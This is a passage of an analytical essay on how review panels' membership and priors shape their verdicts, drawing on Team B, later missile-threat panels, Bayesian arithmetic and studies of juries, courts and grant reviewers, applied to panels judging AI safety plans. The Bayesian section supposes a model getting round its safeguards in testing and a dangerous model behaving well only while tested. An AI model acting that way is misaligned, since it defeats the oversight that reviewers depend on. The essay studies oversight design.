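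It gave two reasons why these contributions were less valuable than they might have been. PFIAB and Bush had set up the exercise so that Team B "reflected the views of only one segment of the spectrum of opinion". The team had also spent much of its effort on old estimates, although PFIAB and Bush had agreed that it would write alternatives to parts of the 1976 estimate.

Pipes had some justification for the second of these. According to the CIA's minutes, he told the team on 25 August that its tasks were to see whether the data allowed a different estimate of the threat and to criticise the estimators' method. Galvin, one of the men behind Cherne's letter, agreed to this plan, so the team had his consent to depart from the letter.

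Bush's representatives were supposed to monitor the exercise. Within a day, the CIA had minutes recording the plan for a lawyer's brief, yet neither the later minutes nor Pipes's account mentions an objection. This supports the committee's complaint that supervision of Team B was "fairly loose".

The committee also blamed the intelligence agencies for the debate at Langley, where they had "needlessly" sent fairly junior specialists to face prominent and articulate opponents. It added that the exercise had wrongly cast the agencies as "doves", when their analysts held a broad range of views. That mistake matters because readers of two rival reports often assume the truth lies somewhere between them. If one report is already a compromise between hawks and doves and the other comes only from hawks, a position halfway between the two will be hawkish.

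There is good evidence that the agencies had hawks of their own. In a February 1977 memorandum on the draft staff review, which the CIA has since released, an intelligence official wrote that he would have signed Team B's report if he had been involved. He added that he had written most of the Air Force dissents the team cited with approval. He conceded that the report was not as well documented as he would have liked, and thought the short deadline might be why.

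The committee advised the government to keep using outside critics, but to choose groups that were "broadly representative in character" and to supervise them more strictly. It wanted no panels with narrow preconceptions "of whatever kind", hard or soft. The most difficult part of this advice is deciding whose range of opinion a panel should represent. The committee did not specify this, so whoever appoints the next panel will have to decide.

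The CIA showed little interest in the lesson. Two days before publication, a CIA official reviewed the committee's statement for secrets. His memorandum, *SSCI Statement on A/B Team* (1978), called the statement "a dead horse which has shown no improvement with age" and suggested that the Director tell the committee's chairman that the issue's time had passed.

### Hart and Wallop

Three senators added separate views. Moynihan, a Democrat, and Wallop, a Republican, supported Team B, while Hart, a Democrat, defended the estimators.

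Hart went further than the committee. He called the exercise camouflage for a political effort and argued that it had "intimidated and stifled" more balanced estimates, because the organisers had picked experts with known views and given them a position to advocate.

Many people have agreed with him about the motive. In *Breaking the ONE*, a study of how the estimates were produced, Pulcini notes that contemporaries and later scholars have generally interpreted the episode in line with the team's hardline membership. But the membership is poor evidence of what the board wanted, because Pipes proposed most of the members himself. The board's letters show mixed motives.

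Hart's colleagues partly contradicted him about Team B's effect. The committee rejected a press report that Team B had turned the 1976 estimate "around 180 degrees". If the estimate had mostly moved before Team B wrote anything, then Team B cannot have stifled much that year. The clearest case of outsiders pushing a figure in the wrong direction in 1976 is missile accuracy, and those outsiders were a technical team that the committee praised.

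Hart also thought the exercise unnecessary because agencies could already dissent in the text of an estimate. Wallop replied that until recently dissenters had been confined to "little footnotes", and had only just won the right to present their views in parallel text. If so, the agencies had already begun a simpler reform that served some of the same purpose.

Wallop's main objection, that nobody can judge an estimate's quality without judging its accuracy, is too strong. A forecaster who predicts a Soviet build-up whatever the evidence shows will be right whenever the Soviets build up, even though his method is useless. Someone appointing a panel also has to judge the procedure beforehand, because the facts may take decades to emerge. Nobody in Washington in 1978 had access to the Soviet papers that Podvig later used to check the accuracy figures.

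But he was right that the committee could not avoid judging substance, since it called some of Team B's criticisms valid. He was also right that a flaw in procedure matters less if it did no harm, and nobody can measure the harm without asking who was correct.

Wallop also asked whether "predetermined" meant that the members had written dishonestly. The word need not imply that, since people who share a strong prior can read ambiguous evidence in good faith and all keep their view. Experiments suggest that discussion among like-minded people can even strengthen the view they share.

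### One-sided advocates and one-sided judges

Moynihan thought the committee had misunderstood the team's purpose. He believed competitive analysis should sharpen the issues and force committees that seek consensus to face the weak points in arguments they have become comfortable with. A challenge team has to differ from the people it challenges, and any team that reaches unwelcome findings will be accused of bias.

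His argument is a good defence of a one-sided *advocate*. An advocate's prior beliefs matter little, since others can check his arguments and evidence. Team B's annex of old estimates was useful in this way, because the CIA's staff could check it against the originals.

The defence fails for a one-sided *judge*, because people rely on a judge's verdict without repeating the work. A verdict is informative only if it could have gone the other way. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that an estimate understates a threat. If a one-sided panel would report an understatement 95 per cent of the time when there was one and 90 per cent of the time when there was not, its report should raise the reader's probability to about 51 per cent. If a mixed panel would report an understatement 80 per cent of the time when there was one and 30 per cent of the time when there was not, its report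 should raise the probability to about 73 per cent.

By the same arithmetic, an unexpected verdict from a one-sided panel is informative. If the first panel had found the estimate sound, the reader's confidence that it was flawed should have dropped to about 33 per cent. Team B's finding that the threat was greater than the estimators believed was the expected verdict, so it was weak evidence.

The commissioners of the exercise treated Team B as something between advocates and judges. They let its members argue like advocates, but nobody with equal standing argued that the estimate was too gloomy, and no judge weighed the case. Newspaper readers heard that a group of eminent outsiders had examined the secret data and found the danger greater than estimated, which sounds like a judge's finding.

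Team B recommended making a similar arrangement permanent, with a team of outsiders to "play the adversary role" perhaps every second year and different members each time. It acknowledged that outsiders would bring their own biases, but argued that they would be free of bureaucratic pressure. Changing the members might produce some balance over a decade or so, but it would not help a President who had to act on one year's report.

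Wallop's proposal was better than the exercise he defended. He wanted separate, competing teams, each making the best case for what the evidence seemed to indicate. The 1976 exercise had only one outside team on Soviet objectives. A second outside team, drawn from people who thought the estimates too alarming, would have answered most of the committee's complaint.

Moynihan proposed judging such disputes by how well each line of argument had predicted and explained recent events. He thought the estimates of the previous dozen years had failed this test, and Team B also failed it on the events that followed.

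### The two technical teams

One technical team studied the accuracy of Soviet missiles, and the other studied Soviet defences against low-flying aircraft. Both worked for the same sponsor and under the same twelve rules as Team B. The committee found "mutual give-and-take" between these teams and the agencies, and thought the teams had clearly made a constructive contribution. There had been little give-and-take with Team B on the broader issues.

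The three teams met on 9 September 1976. According to the CIA's minutes, Roland Herbst, speaking for the accuracy team, explained that nobody could work out a missile's accuracy from its design, because it depended on the quality of the guidance instruments. There were no data on the instruments in two of the newest missiles, the SS-18 and SS-19, but his group believed that Soviet instruments were better than the estimators thought.

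Charles Lerch and Jim Drake spoke for the air defence team. Lerch thought that American B-52 and B-1 bombers would have great difficulty getting through. Drake thought the defenders could probably reduce the attacking force to 10 or 15 per cent of its size. But he reported that Soviet exercises put less emphasis on low-altitude defence than the Americans thought they should, and Lerch answered that such exercises were becoming more common. Both said there was too much data to evaluate in the time available.

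All three teams leaned towards seeing a greater threat. The technical teams differed from Team B in how well they got on with the agencies, and there are several possible reasons for that.

Their questions were easier to test. According to Militarist Monitor's *Remembering Team B*, Paul Warnke later argued that outsiders might usefully evaluate Soviet capabilities but that "independent" analysis of Soviet objectives was never going to work. Accuracy can be measured, and both sides of an argument about it can name a flight test that would change their minds. In 1976, though, they did not have those tests. Herbst's team relied instead on a belief about Soviet instruments, much as Team B relied on a belief about Soviet leaders.

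The two technical panels also had a narrower mandate than Pipes's team. An analyst can raise or lower one figure without admitting that his whole approach is wrong. Pipes's team told the same analysts that they had misunderstood the Soviet Union since 1962, and few people would have conceded that face to face.

The third possible explanation is the members themselves. The CIA presumably looked for specialists when it staffed the technical teams, but that does not prove their priors were mixed. Board members helped select the teams, and Foster and Teller had already complained that the estimates understated Soviet accuracy.

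Since the teams differed in all these ways at once, the comparison cannot show which difference mattered most. It does show that a courteous exchange does not guarantee accuracy, since the accuracy team's challenge moved the estimate further from the truth. Nobody can score the air defence team in the same way, because no American bombers attacked the Soviet Union.

Better evidence about selection comes from inside Team B. When Welch voiced doubts or wrote the draft himself, the team dropped the subject or published a cautious paper. The team kept its claim that the Soviets might already have a working submarine detector, which one determined sceptic might have stopped. These are only a few cases, and Welch may have had less influence than they suggest.

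The belief that Moscow wanted to be able to strike first was also common well outside the team. Podvig attributes it to an influential group of experts and politicians, many of them linked to Nitze's Committee on the Present Danger. By choosing members from that side of the argument, Pipes brought its main assumption into the team, where no one had reason to challenge it.

A mixed team would not have avoided every error. The estimators disagreed a good deal among themselves, yet in the 1970s they still overrated Soviet accuracy and forecast too many warheads. People on all sides of the American debate tended to overestimate both, so a mixed team would probably have done the same.

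### Two later panels on missile threats

In November 1995 the agencies judged in NIE 95-19 that no country except the declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to threaten Canada or the 48 contiguous states in the next 15 years. The Arms Control Association recounts that several members of Congress accused the Clinton administration of influencing the estimate to justify its reluctance to deploy a national missile defence. As in 1975, people who thought an estimate too comforting asked for outside reviewers.

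Congress ordered the Director of Central Intelligence to appoint an independent panel from outside the government. The Director, John Deutch, chose Robert Gates, a former Director, and six others. The CIA's *Missile Threats* (1996), which contains the panel's report, lists their careers. Richard Armitage had served in Reagan's Defense Department, and Arnold Kanter on the first President Bush's national security staff. Janne Nolan had worked on Clinton's transition team. Sidney Drell was a physicist, and Henry Rowen had run the council that oversees the estimates. Jasper Welch had been a member of Team B.

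The panel was more varied than Team B, but the way it was chosen favoured insiders, whatever their politics. Deutch chose the reviewers of his own agencies' work, and he gave the chair to a man who had been responsible for such estimates himself.

The members unanimously found that the analysts had not bent to political pressure. They also found that the technical case for the main conclusion was stronger than the estimate had made it appear, and thought a Third World country was unlikely to develop and test its own intercontinental missile before 2010. They criticized almost everything else. Gates (1996), in *Intelligence Analysis on the Long-Range Missile Threat to the United States*, told the Senate that the estimate was "politically naive" and rushed, and that leaving out Alaska and Hawaii had been foolish. The panel also faulted the estimate for neglecting cruise missiles and short-range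 missiles fired from ships.

GAO, the congressional audit office, had found a different fault. In its testimony *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), it said the estimators had worded their main finding with complete certainty, which gaps in the intelligence did not justify. Gates's panel thought the finding was well founded but also wanted more candour about uncertainty, so the two reviews conflict less than they seem to.

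One recommendation by Gates's panel separated the advocate from the judge more clearly than anything in 1976 did. The estimators had not asked what would happen if an enemy used methods they did not expect, so the panel proposed a "red team" of technically inventive outsiders who would continually look for ways a threat could arrive before 2010. Everyone would know that the red team's job was to find dangers, and someone else would decide how likely they were.

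The review did not satisfy the Republican majority in Congress, which had also provided for a second body, the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States. The commission's *Executive Summary of the Report* (1998) gives its members and main findings. Donald Rumsfeld, a former Defense Secretary, was chairman, and Paul Wolfowitz was a member. Welch and Wolfowitz, who had argued with each other on Team B, thus sat on rival panels.

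The physicist Richard Garwin, another commissioner, wrote in *What We Did* (1998) that Republican leaders nominated six members and Democratic leaders nominated three, including him. Thielmann's *Rumsfeld Reprise* (2003), a critical assessment, points out that this broke with the custom of naming commissioners in proportion to the parties. The Lexington Institute's *Intelligence Leak Confirms Missile Threat Commission's Predictions* describes the commission more favorably, as something both sides had agreed to in order to end an impasse.

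All nine commissioners concluded that North Korea and Iran could inflict major destruction on the United States within about five years of deciding to acquire the means, and Iraq within ten. The Americans might not know about the decision for several of those years.

| Reviewers | Who chose them | Mix of members | Main finding | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team B, 1976 | Bush's staff and Pipes | All known for a gloomier view | Soviets sought war-winning superiority | Wrong on most weapons; partly right on doctrine |
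| Accuracy team, 1976 | Bush, with help from PFIAB | Views not recorded | Soviet missiles more accurate than estimated | Wrong |
| Gates panel, 1996 | Director of Central Intelligence | Both parties' officials, and scientists | No new home-built intercontinental missile likely before 2010 | Right |
| Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | Leaders of Congress, six to three | Opponents and supporters of missile defence | Threat possible within five years of a decision, perhaps without warning | Far too short, if North Korea had already decided |

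Thielmann found that by the summer of 2003 none of the new missile states had tested a missile with half the range of an intercontinental one. North Korea first successfully tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, nineteen years after the commission reported. A defender can reply that the five years ran only from a decision to build such a missile, and that nobody knows when North Korea made that decision. But the commissioners had written that both North Korea and Iran were "even now pursuing" missiles that could threaten American territory, so readers could fairly assume that the five years had already begun.

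The Lexington Institute thought later intelligence had supported the commission's conclusions. That would be weak confirmation if Thielmann is right that the agencies adopted the commission's approach to estimates in 1999, giving more prominence to what "could" happen than to what was likely. They also began to date a threat from a missile's first flight test instead of from when it was ready for use.

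The commission counts against the view that mixing the members is enough. Garwin opposed the planned missile defence but still signed the report. Rumsfeld allowed dissenting footnotes, though the members agreed that each should ideally have the backing of at least two of them, and nobody wrote any. Garwin remembered Rumsfeld as eminently fair, and there is no reason to doubt him.

The commission's question explains more than its membership does. Garwin wrote that he and his colleagues had judged what these countries could do if they gave their missiles priority, paid for them fully and used foreign help well, and had not predicted that any of this would happen. In a passage that PBS quotes, the physicists Lisbeth Gronlund and David Wright criticized the commission for assessing which threats were possible but not which were likely. Optimists and pessimists can easily agree that a threat is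 possible. The commissioners would have been much more likely to disagree about its probability, which they did not estimate.

The commission's supporters made a similar charge against the 1995 estimate. The Heritage Foundation's *The Rumsfeld Commision Corrects Faulty Assesment* suggests that the Clinton administration had framed the criteria to produce a reassuring answer, whereas Congress had asked the commission a straightforward question. Congress did use neutral wording, asking for an assessment of the "nature and magnitude" of the threat, but the commissioners chose to read this as a question about capacity. Gates's panel found no political interference with the analysts, though it agreed that narrowing the estimate's scope was likely to cause problems.

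In 1976, 1996 and 1998 the reviewers' main conclusion suited whoever had done most to appoint them. That is some evidence that selection matters, but there are only three cases, and in each the people who picked the reviewers also helped set the question. The individual signatures are more informative. Welch had signed Team B's report, so his agreement in 1996 that the estimators' main conclusion was sound is stronger evidence than the agreement of a former head of the CIA. Garwin's signature in 1998 is likewise good evidence that a determined country could build a long-range missile faster than the agencies had assumed.

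Supporters of missile defence used the report as evidence that such an attack was likely or that missile defences would work, though Garwin's signature supported neither claim. The *Wall Street Journal* wrote that Congress now had a stronger political case for building the defences urgently. When a *New York Times* columnist called for a rudimentary shield, Garwin had to reply in the same newspaper that the report gave no reason to deploy one.

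## How reviewers' prior views change their verdicts

The reviews of 1976, 1996 and 1998 are too few to show how strongly the choice of reviewers affects a verdict. Part of the effect would remain even if every reviewer reasoned perfectly, and we can calculate its size with probability theory. Psychologists, economists and legal scholars have measured much of the rest, in experiments and in the records of courts and grant committees.

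### Two honest reviewers

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

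Suppose two people review the same safety plan. One starts out thinking the plan has a 50 per cent chance of failing, and the other thinks it has a 1 per cent chance. In a test, the model then gets round one of the plan's safeguards. Both reviewers agree that this result is five times as likely if the plan is going to fail as if it is sound. The first reviewer's odds of failure rise from 1:1 to 5:1, or about 83 per cent. The second reviewer's odds rise from 1:99 to 5:99, or about 5 per cent. If the rule is to approve any plan with less than a 10 per cent chance of failure, the first reviewer rejects the plan and the second approves it, as they would have before the test.

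Neither reviewer has made a mistake, yet the test has widened the gap between them from 49 percentage points to more than 78. Further results of the same strength would eventually bring them together:

| Bad test results so far | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1 | 83% | 5% |
| 2 | 96% | 20% |
| 3 | 99% | 56% |
| 4 | 99.8% | 86% |

This assumes that the results are independent. Four versions of the same test would count for little more than one.

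The rule gives no reason to dismiss a reviewer for having a strong prior. A prior of 1 per cent may reflect long experience with similar systems, and it may be correct. But when priors are this far apart and there are only one or two informative test results, the verdict depends more on who sits on the panel than on those results.

The two reviewers may also disagree about how much a test result proves. Suppose both now think there is a 50 per cent chance that the model is dangerous, and the tests find nothing wrong. One believes the tests would catch a dangerous model nine times in ten, so a clean result lowers that reviewer's figure to about 9 per cent. The other suspects that a dangerous model would behave well during testing and be caught only one time in ten, so this reviewer's figure drops only to about 47 per cent. Team B went further when it treated the missing Soviet submarine detector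 as a sign of concealment. Reviewers with the same prior about the plan can therefore end far apart if they have different priors about the tests.

### Experts who thought they had a side

Applying Bayes' rule to reviewers also means assuming that they assess the evidence in the same way whatever answer they, or the people paying them, would like. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess how dangerous certain offenders were, and led some to believe that they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. According to Big Think, all of them scored the same four files from real past cases.

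The experts scored risk with two standard instruments. Those who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by up to 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores followed a bell curve, a difference that large would mean that a randomly chosen expert on the prosecution's side gave a higher score than one on the defence's side about 73 times in 100, compared with 50 if there were no bias.

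The deception was necessary because lawyers look for experts who are likely to agree with them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* explains that in real trials, nobody can tell whether an expert came to favour the prosecution after being hired or was hired because of existing opinions. Murrie's team chose which side each expert worked for, so the experts' earlier opinions could not account for the gap. In court, both effects probably operate, so the total difference between opposing experts is likely to be larger than in the study.

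Murrie and Boccaccini later sent the participants their scores to compare with everyone else's, but according to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, the experts still did not see themselves as biased. Asking reviewers whether they can be impartial is therefore unlikely to reveal much.

This experiment applies well to reviewers a developer hires. The participants were experienced professionals, and their instruments had scoring rules meant to limit personal judgment. Safety plan reviewers have much more freedom to decide what counts as a serious weakness. However, 0.85 was the largest effect, not the typical one, and the researchers attributed allegiance only to "some" experts. The study also concerns a conflict of interest more than a prior. It shows that working for one side can bias a reviewer's judgment even when the reviewer has no settled opinion about the case, so a panel with a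 balanced mix of opinions could still be biased if the same company paid all its members.

### Why ten reviewers may be little better than one

Enlarging the panel does not remove a bias that all the reviewers share, because averaging their verdicts only removes errors that differ from one reviewer to the next.

Suppose that reviewers are estimating something with a true value, such as the share of dangerous requests that a model's safeguards will let through. Each reviewer's estimate differs from the truth by a shared lean, *b*, plus a personal error. The personal errors have variance *s²*, and the correlation between any two of them is *r*. The mean squared error of the average of *n* estimates is then

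b² + r·s² + (1 − r)·s²/n

The first term is the shared lean. The second is the part of the personal errors that reviewers have in common, perhaps because they read the same papers or rely on the same test. Only the last term shrinks as the panel grows.

If the reviewers lean 30 percentage points too high (*b* = 0.3), the standard deviation of their personal errors is 20 points (*s* = 0.2) and those errors are independent (*r* = 0), one reviewer has a mean squared error of 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. Ten reviewers have 0.09 + 0.004 = 0.094. The square root of the mean squared error gives a rough idea of how far off an estimate usually is:

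| Panel | Shared lean (b) | Correlation (r) | Mean squared error | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 reviewer | 0.3 | – | 0.130 | 36 points |
| 10 reviewers | 0.3 | 0 | 0.094 | 31 points |
| 10 reviewers | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.112 | 33 points |
| 10 reviewers | 0 | 0 | 0.004 | 6 points |

When all the reviewers lean the same way, adding nine more reduces the typical error by only about 5 points. Even a thousand would still be off by about 30 points. They would also agree closely with one another on average, so an outsider could easily mistake their agreement for accuracy.

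One remedy is to recruit reviewers with opposite leans, but these leans cancel only if the true figure lies between the two camps, and completely only if it equals the panel's average. Suppose that half of the panel centres on an estimate of 20 per cent and the other half on 80 per cent, so that the average is 50. If the true figure is 50 per cent, the leans cancel completely. If it is 20 per cent, the average is 30 points too high, as bad as the stacked panel above. If it is 5 per cent, both camps are too high, and the average is 45 points too high while the lower camp is only 15 points too high.

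The better argument for a mixed panel is that the person appointing it does not know which camp is right, not that the truth lies in the middle. In the example where the truth is 20 per cent, someone who picked a camp by tossing a coin would be equally likely to have almost no error or to be 60 points out. Their average squared error would be 0.18, compared with 0.09 for the mixed panel. The squared error of an average can never exceed the average of the squared errors, so mixing is never worse than choosing a camp blindly. It can be worse than choosing the right camp, but only someone who already knew which camp was right could do that reliably.

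### When like-minded people talk

The formula applies to people who write down their estimates separately. Committees talk, and talking can change both the shared lean and the correlation.

In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?*, Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie (2007) had 63 Colorado citizens discuss global warming, affirmative action and same-sex civil unions in groups. Some groups came from Boulder, which is mostly liberal, and the others from Colorado Springs, which is mostly conservative. Afterwards, the liberals were more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives were more conservative. Psychologists call this group polarization. One explanation is that people in like-minded groups hear mostly one side's arguments, and another is that people become more confident when others agree with them.

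An earlier and much larger study, *Deliberating About Dollars* (Schkade, Sunstein and Kahneman, 2000), found a different kind of shift among over 3,000 jury-eligible citizens in more than 500 mock juries. When the juries set punitive damages in dollars, their awards were systematically higher than what the median juror had favoured before discussion. The researchers thought that arguments for a higher award were more persuasive than arguments for a lower one. When jurors instead rated on a scale how severe the punishment should be, discussion raised the high ratings and lowered the low ones, so the form of the question affected the direction of the shift. Discussions of danger might also shift views in one direction, because "better safe than sorry" is often easier to argue than its opposite, although a jury deciding on a punishment is not very similar to a panel estimating a risk.

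Other experiments point the opposite way. Becker, Porter and Centola (2019), in *The wisdom of partisan crowds*, let people exchange information only with members of their own political party. The exchange made the groups more accurate and reduced polarization. This can happen if people close to the truth change their estimates less than people far from it, because the average then moves towards the more accurate estimates.

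The two results conflict less than they seem to, because people in the Colorado study discussed contested policies, where much of the disagreement was about values, while those in the later study were trying to get facts right. In George Washington University's *Echo Chambers May Not Be as Dangerous as You Think*, Becker himself cautions that the participants were motivated to be accurate. Nobody knows whether the finding would hold in a group that wanted to stir up controversy. In *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022) reanalysed four experiments with 2,885 participants and found that the effect of talking depends jointly on how the first estimates are spread out and how centralised the group is, meaning how much a few members influence everyone else.

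A safety review involves both kinds of question. How often a filter fails is a factual question, and like-minded reviewers who want the right answer may improve their estimate by exchanging views. Whether that failure rate is acceptable, or whether a model's odd behaviour in a test is a sign of something worse, is more open to the Colorado effect. However, all these participants were members of the public who spent a short time on the question. Experts with months of access to technical evidence might polarize less because of their knowledge, or they might polarize more because they have reputations to protect.

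Reviewers can also influence one another without deliberating, by seeing each other's scores. *When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts?* describes field experiments in which 369 evaluators from seven universities assessed 97 real research proposals and then saw scores that they believed came from other reviewers. They were more likely to lower their own score after seeing critical ones than to raise it after seeing favourable ones. Whether the other reviewers had a similar intellectual background made no measurable difference. These experiments are closer to expert review than the jury studies are, and they suggest that the harshest reviewer has the most influence when reviewers see each other's scores. For a safety plan, that would probably favour the alarmists. But a reviewer risks little by giving a research proposal a low score, whereas a panel that blocks a commercial product will face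 strong pressure to reconsider.

Mixing the members may not make them listen to one another either. Marks, Copland and colleagues (2019), in *Epistemic spillovers*, found that people thought others who shared their politics were better at a task unrelated to politics, turned to them for help even when others were more accurate, and were more influenced by them. Reviewers who know each other's opinions about AI might likewise ignore a sound technical point because it came from the opposite camp.

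### Mixed and one-party panels of judges

The best evidence on mixed panels comes from the US federal courts of appeals. Three judges usually hear each case, and the courts assign judges to panels more or less at random. Panels therefore get similar cases on average, so any consistent difference in their rulings must come from the judges. Researchers usually classify the judges by the party of the president who appointed them.

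Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman (2004), in *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals*, examined 4,958 published decisions, with 14,874 individual votes, in areas of law where they expected politics to matter. Cohen (2024), in *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions*, assembled about 650,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020, covering almost every kind of appeal. About half a million of these cases were between parties of apparently unequal strength, such as a prisoner and the government.

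| Panel | Liberal rulings in 13 contested areas (Sunstein and colleagues) | Rulings against industry in challenges to environmental rules (Sunstein and colleagues) | Rulings for the weaker party (Cohen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 34% | 27% | 15% |
| Two Republicans, one Democrat | 39% | 55% | 16% |
| One Republican, two Democrats | 50% | 62% | 17% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% | 72% | 20% |

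A lone judge from the other party cannot win a vote, but the majority still rules differently when one is present. In the contested areas, a single Republican among Democrats lowered the share of liberal rulings from 61 to 50 per cent. The effect looks even larger in the environmental cases, where a single Democrat doubled the share of rulings against industry, but there were only 142 of these cases, so the figures for each type of panel are rough.

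The judges' votes depended strongly on their colleagues. Across the areas where politics affected the votes, Democratic appointees who sat with two Republicans voted for the liberal side 45 per cent of the time. Republican appointees who sat with two Democrats did so at almost the same rate, 44 per cent.

Sunstein and colleagues suggest several reasons. Judges in the minority may go along with the others because they are persuaded, or because writing a dissent is not worth the trouble. Three judges of one party may push each other further in the same direction, as the Colorado groups did. A lone judge from the other party can act as a whistleblower, since the majority knows the judge could expose a weak legal argument in a dissent. The voting records do not show how much each explanation contributes. If the whistleblower matters most, a lone dissenter on a review panel would need the right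 to publish a dissent to have the same effect.

Sunstein and colleagues found no effect of party in criminal appeals, property claims against the government, or cases about the limits of federal power, and took this as a sign that judges of both parties often share a professional view of the law. They also expected little effect in the routine cases that courts decide without publishing an opinion. But Cohen, using a larger sample, found that Democratic appointees were more favourable to criminal defendants, and that politics mattered about as much in unpublished cases on uncontroversial subjects as elsewhere. The earlier study covered only 1,176 criminal appeals from three courts, probably too few to detect a small effect.

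The effect is small in most cases. Replacing a panel of three Republican appointees with one of three Democratic appointees raised the weaker party's success rate from 15 to 20 per cent, and in Cohen's regressions it increased the baseline odds by 55 per cent. Most appeals would have ended the same way before either panel. As in the contested areas, a lone Republican restrained two Democrats more than a lone Democrat restrained two Republicans, so a lone dissenter's influence may depend on which side they are on.

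Cohen also answered an argument that two former chief judges, Harry Edwards and Patricia Wald, had made about unanimity. About 97 per cent of the decisions in her data were unanimous, which Edwards took as evidence that judges of both parties usually agree on what the law requires. But Cohen found that even the unanimous decisions varied with the panel's membership. Three judges of one party may all agree on a ruling that three judges of the other party would all have rejected, so unanimity is reassuring only if the panel's members could have been expected to disagree.

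These studies are stronger evidence of cause and effect than the others because they used random assignment, and the judges were making real decisions. In other respects, judging is less like reviewing a safety plan. Judges have statutes and precedents to follow, and a higher court may overturn their rulings. Reviewers of a safety plan have few settled standards, so membership could affect their verdicts as much as it did in the contested areas, or more. But the appointing president's party mostly reflects a judge's values and only partly beliefs about facts. Differences over the probability of a disaster might respond better to evidence.

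### Sincere dissenters and devil's advocates

The organizer of a like-minded panel might try to fix it by asking one member to argue the other side. Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, and her colleagues compared such a devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter in experiments published in 2001.

Nemeth describes one of these experiments in Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018). Each participant considered how much compensation to award in a case and read arguments from other group members, which the researchers had written in advance. On the first ballot, the participant learned that two others also favoured a low award. Another member, person B, either agreed with them or argued for a high award. In some groups person B appeared to believe the argument for a high award, and in others the experimenter had asked person B to play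 devil's advocate. The arguments were identical, so these two conditions differed only in whether participants thought person B meant them.

Afterwards the participants listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a devil's advocate mostly thought of further support for the opinion they already held, while those who had faced a sincere dissenter thought more widely. A follow-up varied what participants knew about the advocate's real opinion, and those who faced a sincere dissenter still did better on the number and quality of the solutions they proposed.

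Nemeth partly explains this in a Behavioral Scientist interview, *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, where she says it is hard to have a real argument with someone who is pretending. A devil's advocate has no opinion of their own to defend or give up, and the others know the objections will stop when the exercise ends. She also points out that a dissenter can be useful even when wrong, because breaking a majority's unanimity makes it easier for everyone else to disagree.

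Assigned dissent can still help, and researchers have studied two forms of it. In the devil's advocate method, someone attacks a plan without having to propose another. In dialectical inquiry, someone presents a rival plan based on opposite assumptions, and the group debates the two. *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, by Stone, Sivitanides and Magro, tested both methods on 25 groups with a complex planning task. The groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions but took longer to develop plans. This suggests that a critic who only looks for faults may be useful for checking the assumptions in a safety plan, since reviewers aren't expected to write a better plan.

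These results only partly apply to expert panels. Nemeth's participants were deciding a case with no correct answer, and the researchers measured the range of their thinking, not the accuracy of a forecast. With 25 groups, the planning experiment could detect only fairly large differences, and it had no sincere dissenter for comparison. Sincerity probably matters more in a live discussion, where people react to each other, than in a written objection that someone else will check.

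### Reviewers who are close to the work

Another way to deal with priors would be to appoint reviewers who have none, or at least no stake in the subject. However, people who have never formed a view about a subject usually know little about it.

Li (2017), in *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, measured this trade-off between knowledge and favouritism at the National Institutes of Health, the main US government funder of medical research, where committees of scientists score grant proposals. Favouritism would lead reviewers to give higher marks to all proposals in their own area, while knowledge would lead them to give higher marks to the good ones and lower marks to the weak ones. Li found that reviewers were both better informed and more biased about proposals in their own area.

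Reviewers' expertise helped funding decisions at least as much as their bias hurt them, so Li concluded that policies favoring impartial evaluators may make those decisions worse.

The error formula helps explain when this would be true. Suppose that specialists lean 20 points in one direction but their personal errors have a standard deviation of only 10 points, while generalists have no lean but their errors have a standard deviation of 30 points. A single specialist has a mean squared error of 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05, against 0.09 for a single generalist. With two reviewers, either kind of panel has an error of 0.045. With ten, the error is 0.041 for specialists and 0.009 for generalists. Expertise therefore matters more than impartiality only on very small panels.

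That result depends on the generalists making independent mistakes, which is a strong assumption because people who know little about a subject often get their ideas from the same few places. If the correlation between the generalists' errors were 0.5, ten of them would have a mean squared error of about 0.05, slightly worse than the ten biased specialists. The numbers are invented, but they show that hiring outsiders helps only if they do not all share the same misconceptions.

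Li's finding applies to safety plans, with some reservations. Her evaluators were experts judging technical work in their own field, much as reviewers of a safety plan do. But a medical committee handles many proposals from many areas, so one member's favouritism towards one area may offset another's. A panel that judges a single plan lacks this protection. The results of medical research can also show later that a reviewer's enthusiasm was justified, whereas evidence about a safety plan may come only after the disaster it was supposed to prevent.

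Specialists can also pass their lean on to the rest of a panel. Miller and Curry, in *Small-Group Dynamics, Ideology, and Decision Making on the US Courts of Appeals*, found that judges who specialise in an area of law vote more consistently with their ideology in that area than other judges do. Judges who sat with a specialist were also especially likely to vote in line with that specialist's ideology. A generalist can reasonably defer to a colleague who knows the subject. But if a panel has only one specialist and the other members all defer, its verdict has the specialist's lean, and the others' agreement adds very little information.

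## What balance means for a panel on AI risk

In 1978 the Senate committee asked for outside panels that were broadly representative but did not specify what they should represent. A panel on AI risk can be balanced in one respect but not in another. For example, its members may have opposite opinions about catastrophe but all own shares in the developer, or have no stake in any company but all have the same training. Four things can tilt a panel: its members' priors about harm, their conflicts of interest, their disciplines, and their personal and funding ties.

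### Opinions, money, training and ties

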